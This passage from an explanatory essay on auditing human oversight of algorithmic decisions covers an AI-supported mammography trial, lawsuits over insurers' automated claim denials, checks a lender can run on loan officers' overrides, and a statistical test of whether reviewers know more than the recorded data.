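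Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The remaining cancers, known as interval cancers, were found between screenings. Both routines correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the extra detection didn't raise the false-alarm rate. Interim results had already shown that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, as ecancer noted in January 2026. That means roughly 1.1 readings per scan instead of two.

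The main test was whether interval cancers would become more common. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 12% difference could be due to chance, but the researchers set out to show only that the AI routine was not meaningfully worse, and they succeeded.

The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, while the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). Most of the extra cancers probably would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still have helped many of these women, though some of the cancers might never have caused harm.

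This is much better evidence than most organizations have for their review systems, because the researchers randomized the whole procedure and followed what happened to the women. But it is weak evidence about women unlike those the AI learned from. The AI assigned a second radiologist based on how suspicious a scan looked, not how unfamiliar it was. If the AI rated an unusual cancer as low risk, the woman might get one reader instead of the two she would have had under the old routine.

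The trial, though large, was also too small to settle that question. If one woman in 1,000 were an outsider, the AI group would contain about 53 of them. At the group's overall rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 women, researchers would expect less than one cancer among those 53. The detection rate for women with extremely dense breasts did rise from 60% to 71.1%, which is encouraging because doctors already know this group is hard to screen, but that result can't show how the system handles women in groups nobody has identified.

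### Lawsuits over review in name only

In Sweden, at least one radiologist read each scan. Patients suing American health insurers allege that the human review of their claims was close to a formality.

In the case against Cigna, the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx picks out claims that don't match preset criteria, and that doctors then reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. They say that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the reviews would have taken about 100 hours in total, compared with 100,000 hours at twenty minutes a claim.

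Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", and it argued in court that its doctors review and decide the claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. The court had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so it made no finding about the 1.2 seconds. But it did interpret the insurance plans, which the plaintiffs say promise that a medical director will decide whether care is necessary. The court held that Cigna couldn't read this promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

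The court sided with Cigna on one factual question, concluding that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna presented evidence that it sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial and that these three had no such letter. They offered nothing to contradict this, so the court dismissed their complaints about PxDx. Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that they apply by 29 October to represent other customers as a class, and that written arguments end in March 2027. A parallel case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

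The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, which, like the tool Walter's insurer used, predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. *AI-Generated Denials*, a note in the *Columbia Law Review*, recounts what one plaintiff, Carol Clemens, alleges. Ten days after she entered a nursing facility, the company refused to pay for a longer stay, although she couldn't walk without help and her doctor had prescribed three more weeks. She appealed and lost within a day. Three days after going home, she fell and suffered a severe brain bleed.

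The company replies that medical directors, not AI, make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In February 2025 the judge ruled that federal law blocked most of the claims, but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. In March 2026 another judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, as ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports.

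The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that customers overpaid for their insurance because the company replaced the claims review process it had promised them with nH Predict. On that theory, review in name only could harm even customers whose claims the company paid. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company add a new defence against this argument and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no decision on whether the case can proceed as a class action and no verdict on whether nH Predict replaced medical judgement.

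### What the 90% figure leaves out

In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) traces the widely reported 90% error rate for nH Predict to the complaint, which says that about 90% of patients who appealed won, but that only about 0.2% appealed. If the company denied 100,000 patients, then 200 appealed, 180 won, and nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 would have won. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

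The reversals are still a bad sign. In 2023, private Medicare plans together denied 3.2 million requests. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the time. So the plans or their overseers reversed roughly one denial in ten, and patients never challenged most of the rest.

Potter also says that, according to internal documents, UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, asking those staff to use their own judgement would have achieved little. An auditor can look for this kind of pressure without internal documents by checking when payments stop. About half of the earlier patients like Walter stayed longer than the 14 days his insurer's model predicted, so if payment for nearly all new patients like him stopped on day 14, staff would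 almost certainly be following the prediction rather than their own judgement.

### What to measure

A lender can run similar checks on its own officers. No single figure is conclusive, and several patterns have an innocent explanation that the lender should rule out before it acts.

| Check | Pattern to worry about | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate by group | One group's rate is far higher than the others' | The system has too little data on that group |
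| Deferral rate over time | The rate suddenly jumps | The applicants or the form have changed |
| Override rate | Officers rarely depart from the score, even on test files with a wrong one | They are following the score |
| Override rate by group | Officers make exceptions mostly for one group | They find some people's stories easier to believe |
| Outcomes of overrides | People approved as exceptions default as often as the formula predicted | The exceptions weren't real ones |
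| Appeals | Few people appeal, and most who do win | The first review misses facts, and many people don't know they can appeal |
| Random sample of cases not deferred | Officers find many applicants who needed a review | The rule defers too few cases |
| Test for added information | Officers can't tell apart people with identical records | They know nothing useful that the record lacks |

Override rates need the most care to interpret. Officers who never overrule the formula may be careless, or the formula may be right about everyone they see. The lender can check for carelessness by adding invented applications with obviously wrong scores to the queue. If the officers notice most of them, a low override rate is less worrying.

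Interpreting a difference in approval rates between groups requires data on outcomes. Suppose officers approve 12% of the applicants the formula refused in rich postcodes and 4% in poor ones. This could be because richer applicants send better documents, or because officers demand stronger evidence from poorer people. If 10% of those approved in rich postcodes default and only 4% of those approved in poor ones do, officers are probably demanding stronger evidence from poorer people.

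Selective labels hide the outcomes of the people the lender refuses. It could approve a few of them at random, if their predicted risk is only just above the limit. With 100 such loans at a 12% risk, it would expect to lose nine times 12 and gain 88, for a net cost equal to the profit on 20 good loans. In return, it would learn whether the 12% was right and how well its officers had judged those people. (A court could not experiment so casually with dangerous defendants.)

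Checking a random sample of the cases the system decided itself is a good way to find common mistakes. If officers check 300 and find nothing wrong, the true rate of such mistakes is probably below 1%. Rare outsiders are harder to find this way. The detector in the earlier example missed only 20 among 9,425 unflagged applicants, so officers would have to read about 4,700 files to find ten of them. It would take less work to choose files that came close to triggering a flag and ask those applicants something the form leaves out, such as how regularly their income arrives.

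### Testing whether reviewers know something the record doesn't

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this that doesn't require reviewers to be more accurate than the formula. It has three steps:

1. Find pairs of people whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Compare the reviewer's decisions about them with what happened.
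3. Swap the two decisions in randomly chosen pairs, and repeat this many times. If the real decisions fit the outcomes much better than the swapped ones do, the reviewer probably knew something that wasn't on record.

One study examined decisions about 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. The study compared 1,000 pairs of patients with identical entries for all nine. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have made the result worse in 42 pairs, better in two, and no different in the rest. If the doctors had been guessing, the 44 pairs that mattered should have split about evenly. The uneven split suggests that the doctors used information the score leaves out. They could ask, for example, whether a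 patient took blood thinners.

The same doctors were right about whether to admit or discharge a patient 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above seven was right 79% of the time. But the doctors sent home only about 1% of the patients who turned out to need the hospital, and the rule would have sent home 27%. A hospital that looked only at the percentage of correct decisions might have replaced doctors who had useful information and good reason to be cautious.

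The test is harder for a lender to run, because it needs outcomes for both people in a pair. The lender could use the officers' provisional decisions about applicants who got loans anyway, including those it approved at random. The lender should also match people on everything in their files. Joan and Paul have the same debt ratio and credit score, so a lender that matched only on those two figures might credit an officer with special insight when she had only read the box marked "self-employed". The lender could add that box to the formula instead of having an officer read it.

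A failed test may only mean that there were too few informative pairs. Most pairs in the hospital study were uninformative. Shah and colleagues also distinguish passing the test from showing that the reviewer's knowledge improves decisions. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, a later paper by Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), uses groups of people who look the same to an algorithm to identify in advance where human judgement improves its predictions. A lender might learn this way that its officers improve predictions a lot when they read builders' accounts, but not at all when they reread salaried applicants' forms. It could then have officers spend that rereading time on the builders, or let them phone the salaried applicants and run the test again.
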